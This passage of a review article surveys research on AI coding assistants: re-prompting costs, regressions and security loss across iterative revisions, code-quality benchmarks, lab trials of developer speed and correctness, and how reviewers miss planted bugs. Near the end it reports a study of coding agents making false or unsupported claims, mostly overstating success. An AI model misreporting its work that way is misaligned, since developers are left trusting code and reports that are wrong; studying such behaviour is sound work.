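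The results of these studies suggest a better restart than the one Adnan and Kuhn tested, though none of the studies tried it on real projects. Adnan and Kuhn's script returned to the original problem statement and discarded everything the failed attempts had revealed. A developer can instead start a new chat with one complete request that includes the requirements they forgot the first time and the approaches that failed. The model then has that information without the rest of the old conversation.

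### When another prompt is worth it

Whether another prompt saves time on average depends on how likely it is to succeed and how long it takes compared with doing the job by hand. Suppose an attempt takes *c* minutes to write, wait for and check, and succeeds with probability *p*, while doing the job by hand takes *H* minutes. A developer who tries once more, and does the job by hand if that fails, expects to spend *c* + (1 − *p*)*H* minutes. This is less than *H* only if *p* is greater than *c*/*H*.

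With *c* = 4 and *H* = 30, the threshold is 4/30, or 13%. In the example with 100 bugs, the second attempt has a 17% chance of success and saves a minute on average. The third has a 6% chance and loses two minutes on average. The minutes already spent don't appear in the formula, so they are no reason to continue.

The developer doesn't know in advance whether a bug is easy, but each failed attempt makes that less likely. At the start, 60% of the bugs are easy. After one attempt, 14% of the remaining bugs are easy, and after two, fewer than 2% are.

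The threshold varies a lot between people and tasks. If an attempt takes one minute, the threshold falls to 3%, and even the hard bugs are worth another try. A quick "still not working" is then more reasonable than it looks, as long as prompting and checking the result really take only a minute. For a beginner who would need four hours to do the job by hand, four-minute attempts are worthwhile at any chance of success above 1.7%. Beginners may therefore be right to keep prompting for longer than experts, although their prompts may also be less likely to succeed.

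The rule covers only the next attempt and assumes that its prompt will be much like the last. A new failing test or a better description of the fault can raise *p*, so a third attempt that adds such information may be worth making even when repeating the same prompt isn't. Repetition can also be a sign that the attempts are getting nowhere. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for repairing programs that run on graphics chips, ends a run early on any of four signals that attempts are using up the budget without real progress, such as duplicate code.

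### Fixes that only look right

The calculation so far assumes that a failed fix is obvious. Now suppose that in another 3% of attempts the code looks right but is wrong, and that each such mistake eventually takes 120 minutes to deal with, including the time to do the job properly. The developer saves 30 minutes now but spends 120 later, a net loss of 90. Averaged over all attempts, this adds 0.03 × 90, or 2.7 minutes per attempt, to the original 4. The threshold rises from 13% to 6.7/30, or 22%, and the second attempt no longer saves time on average.

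A test that catches every false fix turns each one into an ordinary failed attempt. If running the test adds a minute per attempt, the threshold is 5/30, or 17%, and the second attempt roughly breaks even. In this example, checking is worth the time even though only one attempt in 33 produces a false fix.

A fix can also be correct and still break something else. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 tasks, using eight-turn conversations in which the requirements changed. In 40–73% of tasks, depending on the model, the code lost behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. For five of the six models, the largest losses came at the second or third turn, so even short conversations carry this risk. Requests to handle errors or accept more kinds of input caused much of the loss. A developer might check such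 additions by trying only the new case, which would not reveal what had broken elsewhere.

*CodeChat-Eval* (2026) also reports a loss of correctness over several rounds of follow-up requests, ranging from 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano to 69.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gap suggests that better models lose less, but GPT-5 Nano is a small model, so the result is weak evidence about the best current ones. The usual failure seems to be that the model breaks working code while carrying out a new request. In *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (2026), this was 26 times as common as bringing back a bug that had already been fixed in the conversation.

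### Security over ten rounds

Ordinary tests often miss security problems, because insecure code can return all the right answers. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that they had checked for vulnerabilities. They used four kinds of prompt, which asked for speed, new features, better security or just better code. For each kind, GPT-4o revised every program ten times, with each revision feeding into the next round, which produced 400 versions in total.

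Versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Of the 387 distinct vulnerabilities, 158 came from prompts for new features and 38 from prompts for security. In one case, the researchers asked GPT-4o for a faster memory function, and in the first round it removed the check that kept data within its allotted space. In another, they asked only for an improved database function. By the second round, the code had lost the standard defence against attackers who type commands into a form, which is to keep user input separate from the database command.

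The starting programs had no vulnerabilities, so the count could only stay at zero or rise. Some increase is therefore unsurprising, but the clean start doesn't explain why the count kept growing. Complexity may be part of the reason. Each 10% increase in complexity came with about 14% more vulnerabilities. The study didn't compare these results with those of developers adding features by hand, which would also make a program more complex.

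In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 24 Python and Java programs. They used four kinds of prompt on each program, for a total of 96 chains of ten revisions, and counted warnings from Semgrep, an automatic scanner. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the chains ended with more warnings than they began with. The share was highest for feature requests (52.8%) and lowest for security requests (28.6%).

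They then tested three other models, this time counting only warnings of high or critical severity. The share of chains that got worse was 10.5% for GPT-5 Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. These shares aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 43.7% because they use a narrower count, and they leave out the chains that improved. Over ten rounds, the average number of serious warnings per chain barely changed, rising by 0.13 for GPT-5 Nano and falling by 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3.

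Semgrep can miss security problems, though, because it looks for dangerous patterns in the code, and a missing defence leaves no pattern to match. When a prompt asked for simpler code, one model deleted a function that validated user input, and Semgrep raised no warning. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code as well. In 42.5% to 52.5% of chains, it found more reliability problems, such as unfinished functions, at the end than at the start. But the average number of these problems fell slightly for two of the three models, so again many chains must have improved.

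When the researchers rejected every GPT-5 Nano revision that added scanner warnings, hidden security problems increased in 20.8% of chains (20 of 96), compared with 12.5% (12 of 96) without the scanner. They suggest that clean scans led the model to make larger changes. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, because the difference is only eight chains and the figure was 12.5% again when the researchers used the scanner together with ordinary tests. The result is therefore weak grounds for avoiding scanners. It is safer to conclude only that a clean scan doesn't show that the defences are still there.

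### SlopCodeBench

Code can also become harder to work on while still passing its tests. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure this, with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and must extend its own earlier code. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules throughout the first version has to rework them later.

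The agent can't see the tests or the earlier conversation. Only the files carry over from one prompt to the next, so any decline comes through the code itself, and clearing the chat wouldn't prevent it.

None of the 15 models got through a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is severe because each checkpoint repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make later checkpoints fail too. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints without the repeated tests, and 66.8% when only the core functions were tested.

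Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. They start with cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every branch. Each function then gets a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total function mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function of 100 lines with complexity 16, and ten functions of 16 lines with complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160. The small ones have a mass of 4 × √16 = 16 each, or 160 together. Erosion is therefore 160/320, or 0.5.

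Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing:

verbosity = (flagged lines or duplicated lines) / all lines

The formula counts a line once even if it is both flagged and duplicated.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a programmer would normally write one helper function. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) suggests that training may cause verbose code, since reward models tend to favour longer answers, but the work it cites didn't study code quality directly.

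For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python repositories written by humans. Agents' code was twice as eroded (0.68 against 0.34) and 2.3 times as verbose (0.44 against 0.19). Its erosion also grew five times as much per step, but this comparison is weak because an agent's step adds a whole feature, while a human's step is one commit, which may change a single line. The verbosity patterns come partly from wasteful code that agents wrote, so they may miss the ways humans waste lines. Duplication is a fairer measure and accounts for most of the growth in verbosity. It rose by 96% over the runs, while the density of flagged patterns rose by only 0.3%.

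In the main test, the prompt told the agents only to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies. The researchers also tried an "anti-slop" prompt that listed habits to avoid.

| | Erosion, plain → anti-slop | Verbosity, plain → anti-slop | Checkpoints passed, plain → anti-slop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
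| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |
| Human repositories | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |

Orlanski and colleagues stress that the prompt improved the starting point but mostly didn't stop the decline. Only GPT 5.4's code improved from start to finish. Still, the table weakens the headline comparison, because with one added prompt, two of the three models wrote code that was less eroded than the average human repository and only slightly more verbose. Much of the twofold gap seems to come from not asking the agents to write clean code. However, the study's two quality prompts raised costs by 12.1% on average, and GPT 5.5 passed 11 fewer checkpoints with this one.

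Feedback during the work is more effective than a prompt at the beginning. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents working on SlopCodeBench received reports that flagged complex functions, and they re-edited 87–94% of those functions. Erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. Scores on the hidden tests showed no detectable change, so the tidier code was not correct more often, at least in programs this small. Some of the improvement may also be cosmetic. In the example, splitting the function of complexity 16 into two of complexity 8 lowers erosion from 0.5 to zero, even if the result is no easier to understand.

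Newer models have come out since Orlanski and colleagues ran their tests. Dobler (2026), in *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu*, reported in November that agents write better code in newer benchmarks, but that in 73–100% of solutions they rebuild functions that existing libraries provide. Measures of erosion and duplication would not detect a rebuilt function that is short, simple and unique within the project.

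*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) also compared agents building on their own work over several rounds with agents extending a correct reference version. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points lower when they built on their own work. Because the tests accumulate, some of that gap must come from early mistakes that keep failing the same tests. The weaker agents mostly missed early requirements, while the strongest more often failed at corrections or broke something that had worked.

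### Why some loops improve the code

In other experiments, repetition clearly helps. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) tested four models on the 32 problems those models had failed most often, out of 450 from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Each model had ten attempts at each problem. After a failure, it received either the error message or the failed test with the expected and actual output. All four models improved. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the 32 problems at its first attempt but 22 within ten, at the researchers' chosen settings.

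The feedback explains much of the difference from the security experiments. A message that gives the input, the wrong output and the right output shows that the code is broken and helps the model find the fault. "Please improve this code" contains no evidence of a fault, yet the model changes the code anyway, and when nothing needs fixing, each change can break something.

The experiments also measure different things. Zhang and Kothari counted a problem as solved if any of the ten attempts passed, so further attempts could not lower the score. Shukla and colleagues counted vulnerabilities in code that started with none, which left no room for improvement. The same loop could produce both results if a program lost a security check while being revised to pass its tests.

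We also don't know how much of the LeetCode gain came from feedback. Zhang and Kothari compared ten attempts with feedback to a single attempt, not to ten independent attempts without it. A model with an 11% chance of success on each independent attempt would also solve about 69% of problems within ten attempts, the same share as the study's 22 out of 32. They also chose problems that the models had already failed, so some improvement on a second try was likely even without feedback.

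Their figures by type of error are better evidence that the content of the feedback matters. They counted an error as fixed if the next version passed more tests, even if it didn't pass all of them. The models fixed 88% of compile errors in Java and 83% of runtime errors in Python, where the message usually names the problem, but about a third of wrong answers and a fifth of programs that ran too slowly. For slow programs, the feedback said only that the code had exceeded the time limit and needed a faster algorithm. On one such problem, DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the limit ten times in a row. Slow programs may just be harder to fix, but the repeated message also gave the model little information about how to fix the code. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, fixed 52–60% of wrong answers, and the other two fixed 24–31%, so the model's ability to use the feedback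 matters as well.

Giving a model more information about a bug can help or hurt. In one case from *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in systems that run across several computers, nine of ten models failed when they had only the code. All ten fixed the bug when they also received a table of the system's permissions after it recovered from a crash. In another case, the extra information was accurate but described a symptom far from the cause, and two models that had found the fault without it failed when they had it. One of them, GLM 5, had repaired the right part of the program in 35 steps, but with the extra information it ran out of time before producing any fix.

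## Laboratory experiments on speed and correctness

To test whether an AI assistant helps developers finish sooner, researchers give a group of developers the same task, let some of them use an assistant, and record how long each person takes and whether the result works. Researchers can also use a script to have a model revise code ten times and see how the code changes, but that doesn't measure whether a developer would have finished sooner without the model.

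Researchers can either ask everyone to work until the tests pass and compare how long they take, or set a time limit and count how many people finish and how many solve the task correctly. The best-known early results are comparisons of completion times.

### From a small web server to Google

In the GitHub trial mentioned earlier, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers in spring 2022 to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Programmers with Copilot took 55.8% less time. *Dear Diary* (2024) adds that the two groups didn't differ significantly in how many people finished. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) found that the 55.8% figure was the most frequently repeated productivity number in the literature it collected, although the figure comes from a single two-hour exercise.

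The exercise probably suited the tool, because a basic web server is a standard task with many public examples, and the programmers' code didn't have to fit an existing project.

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) used that task as the basis for one closer to work at Google. They gave 96 of the company's engineers ten files with 474 lines of code and asked them to add a service that logs messages from a made-up product, and to update the build files and tests. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, could use three AI features: completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and one that edits code on written request. Ninety-three engineers completed the task, which required all the tests to pass.

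The engineers took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without, a difference of 16%. The researchers' best estimate is 21% less time with AI. For this estimate, they adjusted for differences between the engineers, such as seniority, and compared times on a logarithmic scale so that a few very long sessions didn't dominate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% less time to 3% more, so it just includes no effect.

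The interval is wide because engineers differ so much. Time on the task ranged from 4 to 271 minutes, and an engineer one standard deviation slower than average took about twice as long. That variation makes an effect of a fifth hard to detect. An experiment of this size can distinguish a large saving from none, but not a 10% saving from a 30% one. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many engineers.

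Paradis and colleagues think their effect was smaller than the one Peng and colleagues found mainly because the participants differed. About half of Peng's freelancers earned less than $10,000 a year, while everyone in the Google trial was a full-time engineer. But the tools and tasks also differed, and two experiments aren't enough to tell how much each difference mattered. Each company was also testing its own product, a risk that the Google researchers acknowledge.

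### A second developer takes over

Writing code quickly is less valuable if the next developer struggles to work with it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-assisted code causes this problem, with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, between October 2024 and January 2025. In the first phase, participants submitted 76 solutions that added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, 39 written with AI and 37 without. Most of the AI users chose Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and none handed the whole task to an agent.

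The median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. Borg and colleagues call this result observational because they gave AI to people who already used and liked it. They did this to keep participants from secretly using AI when told not to. The AI group had more Java beginners, which would tend to hide some of the benefit, but its members had also chosen a way of working that suited them, which would tend to exaggerate it. Only about a third of the people assigned to either group submitted a working solution, and those who were struggling may have been the most likely to drop out.

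The times are approximate. About half of all participants took breaks, so for 67 people the researchers replaced the recorded time with the person's own estimate, to the nearest half hour.

Habitual AI users saved more time. Their saving was 55.9% according to the abstract and about 60% according to the analysis in the paper, with a 95% range from 31% to 77%. Practice may make the tools more useful, or people who benefit most from the tools may become habitual users. The Google trial doesn't show which explanation is right, since engineers who used AI more often in their daily work didn't gain detectably more from it.

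The second phase was a randomised trial. Another 75 developers were each randomly assigned someone else's solution and had to extend it, without AI, so that users could also search by cost.

| | Original written with AI (40 developers) | Original written without AI (35 developers) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend it | 136 min | 173 min |
| CodeHealth afterwards (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Share of lines the tests run | 70% | 70% |
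| Developers' rating of their own productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeHealth, a score from Borg's employer, CodeScene, deducts points for patterns such as functions with too many branches. None of the differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for time runs from 90 minutes shorter to 38 minutes longer.

This isn't evidence that the two kinds of code are equally easy to maintain. The researchers had planned for at least 128 developers in this phase, but with 75 they had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. If AI-assisted code took the next developer twice as long, these data would be surprising, but they are compatible with a slowdown of a fifth.

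The experiment was also an easy test of maintenance. The application had about 2,500 lines, and each solution was changed only once more, in some cases with fewer than 20 lines of code. In SlopCodeBench, by contrast, agents' code got worse over several extensions. Four of the AI-assisted solutions added more than 2,000 lines each, while the longest solution without AI added 660. CodeHealth is an average over the files, so it doesn't fall just because a project has grown, even though developers have to find their way around the extra code.

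### Finished and correct

When developers decide for themselves that they are done, completion rates can be a poor measure of success. Several experiments from 2026 score completion and success separately.

Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, gave 16 people faulty database queries to repair, with 20 minutes for each query. Each participant was assigned three tasks with ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5) and a search engine, and one with the search engine alone. Participants completed 74.4% of tasks with ChatGPT and 31.2% with search alone. They submitted a correct query in only 64.9% of all completed tasks.

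*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026) studied creative problem solving by giving 20 students four Python tasks each, two with Copilot's chat running GPT-4.1 and two with no outside help. Expert raters judged separately whether each solution's code ran and whether the idea behind it was correct. With Copilot, 35 of 40 submissions ran and 32 had a fully correct idea, so at least three ran without a fully correct idea. Without Copilot, 19 ran and 18 had a correct idea.

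Wu and colleagues tested 62 people with AI and 14 without it on 25-minute tasks. The AI users produced 22 finished but wrong results, while none of the people without AI finished.

| | Finished, with AI | Finished, without AI | Correct, with AI | Correct, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues | 32 of 43 | 5 of 16 | 23 of 43 | 1 of 16 |
| Saghi and colleagues | 35 of 40 (code ran) | 19 of 40 (code ran) | 32 of 40 (idea) | 18 of 40 (idea) |
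| Wu and colleagues | 32 of 62 | 0 of 14 | 10 of 62 | 0 of 14 |

Each study's comparison with a group without AI has weaknesses. Sullivan and colleagues don't compare correctness between conditions, because each participant did only one task without the model, and participants finished only five of those tasks. One more correct answer would have doubled the search-only score. Wu and colleagues didn't assign participants to groups at random. In the study by Saghi and colleagues, the students without Copilot couldn't search the web or read documentation. Few programmers would accept those limits in ordinary work, so the comparison probably makes Copilot look better than it would against normal practice.

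Scoring correctness separately from speed can make AI look better. The students spent 566 minutes in total with Copilot and 703 without it, a saving of about a fifth. But they produced 3.4 correct ideas an hour with it and 1.5 without, so measuring time alone would have missed most of the difference. The Copilot solutions were longer (75 lines on average against 46) and scored lower on an index of maintainability, although nobody tested this by maintaining them afterwards.

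In the SQL experiment, people working with a GPT model got 72% of their completed tasks right, while GPT-5.4 on its own reached 90–100% accuracy at debugging the same queries, although results varied with the task and the model. One reason may be that participants often didn't ask the model for the answer. They asked only for help with understanding in about 41% of prompts, and asked it to find or fix the fault in 26%. One participant sent part of a query and asked for "just a small hint". Undergraduates put the model's code into their solution in 36% of tasks, compared with 93% for graduate students. Experiments like this measure how people choose to use a model as well as how good the model is, and someone who wants to learn SQL may have good reason not to use the fastest method.

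### When the gain is large

The benefit of AI varies a lot with the task. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students took about four minutes on an easy task with or without AI. On a harder one, they averaged 5.9 minutes with AI and 11.4 without. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports a similar pattern with Copilot. Everyone completed the simpler task. The harder one used OAuth, a standard way to let one service access an account on another. On that task, 20 of 22 people produced working code with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it. The average times were 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without.

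The 63% time saving in that experiment is larger than the one Peng and colleagues found, but the success rates with and without Copilot differed so much that the times are harder to interpret than the rates themselves. An average over only the people who succeeded leaves out the 12 who failed without Copilot and might have needed the longest, while an average over everyone counts the time at which somebody gave up as a completion time.

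Large gains seem most likely on tasks that are hard for the person and easy for the model, such as OAuth, which is difficult for someone who has never used it but routine for a model trained on thousands of examples. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a small industrial trial with robotics engineers, may be an example of the opposite. On the first day, developers with a coding agent finished 3 of 12 tasks within the time limit, and on every task they took at least as long as those without AI. On one 30-minute task, both developers with the agent ran out of time, while the two without it finished in 14 and 26 minutes. The agent-assisted solutions also violated the project's rules more often (25 times against 11). With so few developers, one person's bad day could change the result, so the trial mainly shows that an agent doesn't guarantee a gain.

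A larger experiment with an agent had a more favourable initial result. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that only helped with syntax, and asked them to build a variation on tic-tac-toe as a web page. The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, and novices with the agent did as well as experts with it. When everyone then had to extend their own page with only the chatbot, the former agent users did little better than the others despite starting from better code, apparently partly because they understood it less well. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, already an old model by then, and there was no group without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much time a current agent saves over working by hand.

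### From set tasks to ordinary work

Laboratory tasks have to be small enough to finish in one sitting, which can change what the experiment measures. Saghi and colleagues switched off Copilot's automatic completion after finding in pilot sessions that it often supplied most of a solution before participants had started thinking about the problem. A tool will rarely supply most of a change to a large project that early.

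Most laboratory tasks also need little knowledge that isn't in the instructions, whereas the Microsoft developers observed by Kumar and colleagues often had to add such knowledge to their prompts. Participants are all new to the code, so an assistant that can explain it quickly is unusually helpful. In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, participants mentioned trouble setting up the software 25 times in their comments, and only one of those mentions came from someone using AI. Developers who have worked on a project for years don't have that problem, which is one reason to run trials on people's own projects, as METR did.

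Tests that participants can run while they work also make checking easier. In the Google trial, engineers were finished once all their tests passed. In ordinary work, somebody first has to decide what the code should do and which cases to test, and an assistant's mistake in a case nobody thought of can go unnoticed. Such mistakes, and code that is hard to change, mostly cause problems after an experiment has ended.

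Even if the time saved on coding is real, it is a smaller percentage of the whole working week. If a developer spends 12 of 40 hours on the kind of work these experiments test, a 55.8% saving frees 6.7 hours, or 17% of the week, and a 21% saving frees 2.5 hours, or 6%.

The argument for fixed tasks is that they are the best way to hold the outcome constant. Outside the laboratory, AI can change what developers do as well as how fast they do it. Someone who used to fix a bug in two hours may now fix it, add tests and update the documentation in the same time, and a record of completion times would show no gain. Someone else may split one change into three pull requests and appear three times as productive. These problems mostly disappear when everyone has to build the same thing, and researchers can check the results against a known right answer.

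Laboratory experiments on speed are worth continuing, but their completion times are comparable only if participants aim for the same standard. Borg and colleagues deliberately did not specify the required quality. Some participants did the minimum while others spent hours tidying the code, and one spent 13 hours on the second task. These differences added noise that random assignment couldn't remove from a sample of 75. A precise definition of "finished" would have made the times easier to compare, but it would also have made the work less like a normal job.

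To give everyone the same task, researchers have to write down everything the solution must do, which is also what a coding agent needs to do the task alone. As models improve and agents complete more of these tasks unaided, the time with AI approaches the time it takes to paste in the instructions and wait. The saving would be real, but it would be weak evidence about jobs where working out what to ask for takes most of the time.

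## Whether developers accept wrong code, and what makes them check

In several of the speed experiments, people finished with wrong code, but those results don't show how often developers miss an assistant's mistakes. Researchers have studied this more directly by setting security tasks, where unsafe code can do everything the instructions ask for, and by planting mistakes and counting how many people catch them.

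### Insecure code that felt secure

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, most of them students, five short programming tasks that each contained a security trap. They gave 33 people, chosen at random, an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. The other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web and knew that the tasks were about security.

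| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, 36% of people with the assistant wrote code that would run commands an attacker typed in place of a student's name, compared with 7% of people without it.

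The abstract says that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code", which is a little stronger than the data support. Some of the differences on single tasks were significant, but when the researchers combined the tasks and adjusted for people's backgrounds, the result just missed significance (p = 0.056). The best estimate is that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, with a 95% interval from a 72% reduction to a 2% increase. The comparison group was so small that one person could change its percentages by seven points.

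On every task, people with the assistant also gave their answers a higher average security rating than people without it did. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, people with the assistant rated its security at 3.5 out of 5, while people without the assistant rated it at 2.0.

The people who wrote secure code tended to trust the assistant less. In the file task, their average trust was 1.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 among those who wrote insecure code. However, only four of the 33 people wrote a secure answer to that task. It's also unclear whether lower trust led to more secure code, since someone who can spot insecure code has good reason to distrust an assistant that produces it.

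Participants who reworked their prompts also tended to get better results. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed the model's temperature (a setting for how varied its output is) gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. The setting may have helped, but people who experiment with settings are probably also more comfortable with programming. Participants often pasted the assistant's last output back in as the next prompt, but those who ended up with secure code did this less. Most of the secure answers (87%) differed considerably from anything the assistant had written.

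Other experiments have found less harm to security. According to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students a task in C and found that Codex made their code more correct while adding at most 10% more critical security bugs. Asare and colleagues tested Copilot with 25 people and found that it improved security on the harder problem but had no significant effect on the easier one.

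The same paper's own experiment, with 44 professionals and a version of Copilot running GPT-4o, found no significant effect on security. Nobody wrote fully secure code with or without Copilot, although the researchers had told everyone that security would count. For example, every participant who set up an encrypted connection forgot to check that the server's name matched its certificate. When almost everyone makes the same mistakes unaided, an experiment can hardly detect harm from the assistant. Participants were also overconfident with or without Copilot. On the connection task, only one of the 22 people with Copilot and three of the 22 without it said their code was insecure.

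The evidence that assistants make people's code less secure is mixed and comes from old models, but the evidence that people fail to notice insecure code is more consistent. That failure matters more if developers leave security until the end, as they seem to do. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 15 professional engineers tended to think about security when they reviewed the assistant's code, whereas they used to think about it while writing.

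### Planted mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review an agent's work. They gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a mistake that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a mistake that the tests didn't catch. The researchers had told the programmers that the tests covered only basic functionality.

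Participants submitted code that still contained the silent mistake in 43 of 71 cases (61%). In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the example in the instructions or testing a cancelled charge would not. The researchers went through the recordings to see how close each person came to a test with a refund.

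| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Did general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the mistake but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the mistake but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the mistake | 28 |

Few of these failures were due to laziness. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than they had to, but their checks often could not have exposed the mistake.

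People do little better when someone shows them exactly what to judge. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to assess assertions written by models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. An assertion is a line that stops a program if a stated condition is false. One was supposed to check whether any two numbers in a list are close together, but it skipped pairs of equal numbers, such as two 3s. Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was around 4 out of 5 for both kinds.

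Neither figure is a general rate at which developers accept wrong code. In the Python tasks, people fixed between 8% and 75% of the silent mistakes, depending on the task, so a different set of mistakes could have produced a very different average. The participants also had little to lose. One said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if the stakes were high.

People respond to failures they can see. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), 917 students on a C course used an assistant that deliberately broke nearly every correct answer before showing it. The students were warned that the code was likely to contain mistakes, and they could run tests that showed failures. They more often edited the code to repair a planted bug, and tended to rewrite the prompt when their own description of the task caused the failure. Their next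 attempt was also more likely to succeed when the bug was planted. The experiment measured repair, so it doesn't show how many bugs the students would have missed without the tests.

Programming experience seems to help people catch mistakes. In the Python experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Among the 15 engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive*, years of experience didn't reliably predict how secure their code was, perhaps because many good programmers know little about security.

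There is less evidence about time pressure. Reviewers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described pressure to review faster, and one said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses the effect of time pressure, but it relies on an experiment in pathology.

These experiments also don't isolate the effect of an assistant's tone. The closest evidence is about comments that explain an assertion. Participants were more confident with a poor comment than with none (4.25 versus 3.99 out of 5), and less accurate with a poor comment than with a good one.

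A confident agent can also report success it hasn't achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) analysed 339 false or unsupported claims from real coding sessions, 69.3% of which overstated how well the task had gone. The researchers found these claims by looking for cases where a developer objected and the agent admitted the problem, so the sample, like the counts of pushback, leaves out false claims that developers believed.

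### Why checking fails

A mistake in an assistant's code usually looks like the code around it. A human author who was unsure might leave a clumsy name or an apologetic comment, which gives a reviewer somewhere to start. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) find polished AI code harder to review partly because they have to reconstruct what it was meant to do. The code that ignored refunds added up charges correctly and was wrong only because it didn't meet a requirement written elsewhere.

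The reviewer can accept the code with almost no effort, but to find that mistake they have to reread the requirements, think of a case with a refund, work out the right balance and run the code. Asking an assistant to explain the code may not make this easier. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help with reading code increased people's workload at every level of experience, apparently because they had to compare the AI's account with their own understanding as well as read the code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work.

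A run of good results makes checking seem less worthwhile. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person described checking an AI's work at first and stopping "once I know it is doing a good job". But a mistake nobody notices feels like a success. Suppose an assistant gets 10 of 100 tasks wrong and the developer catches four. To the developer, the assistant appears to be right 96% of the time, so they may check less.

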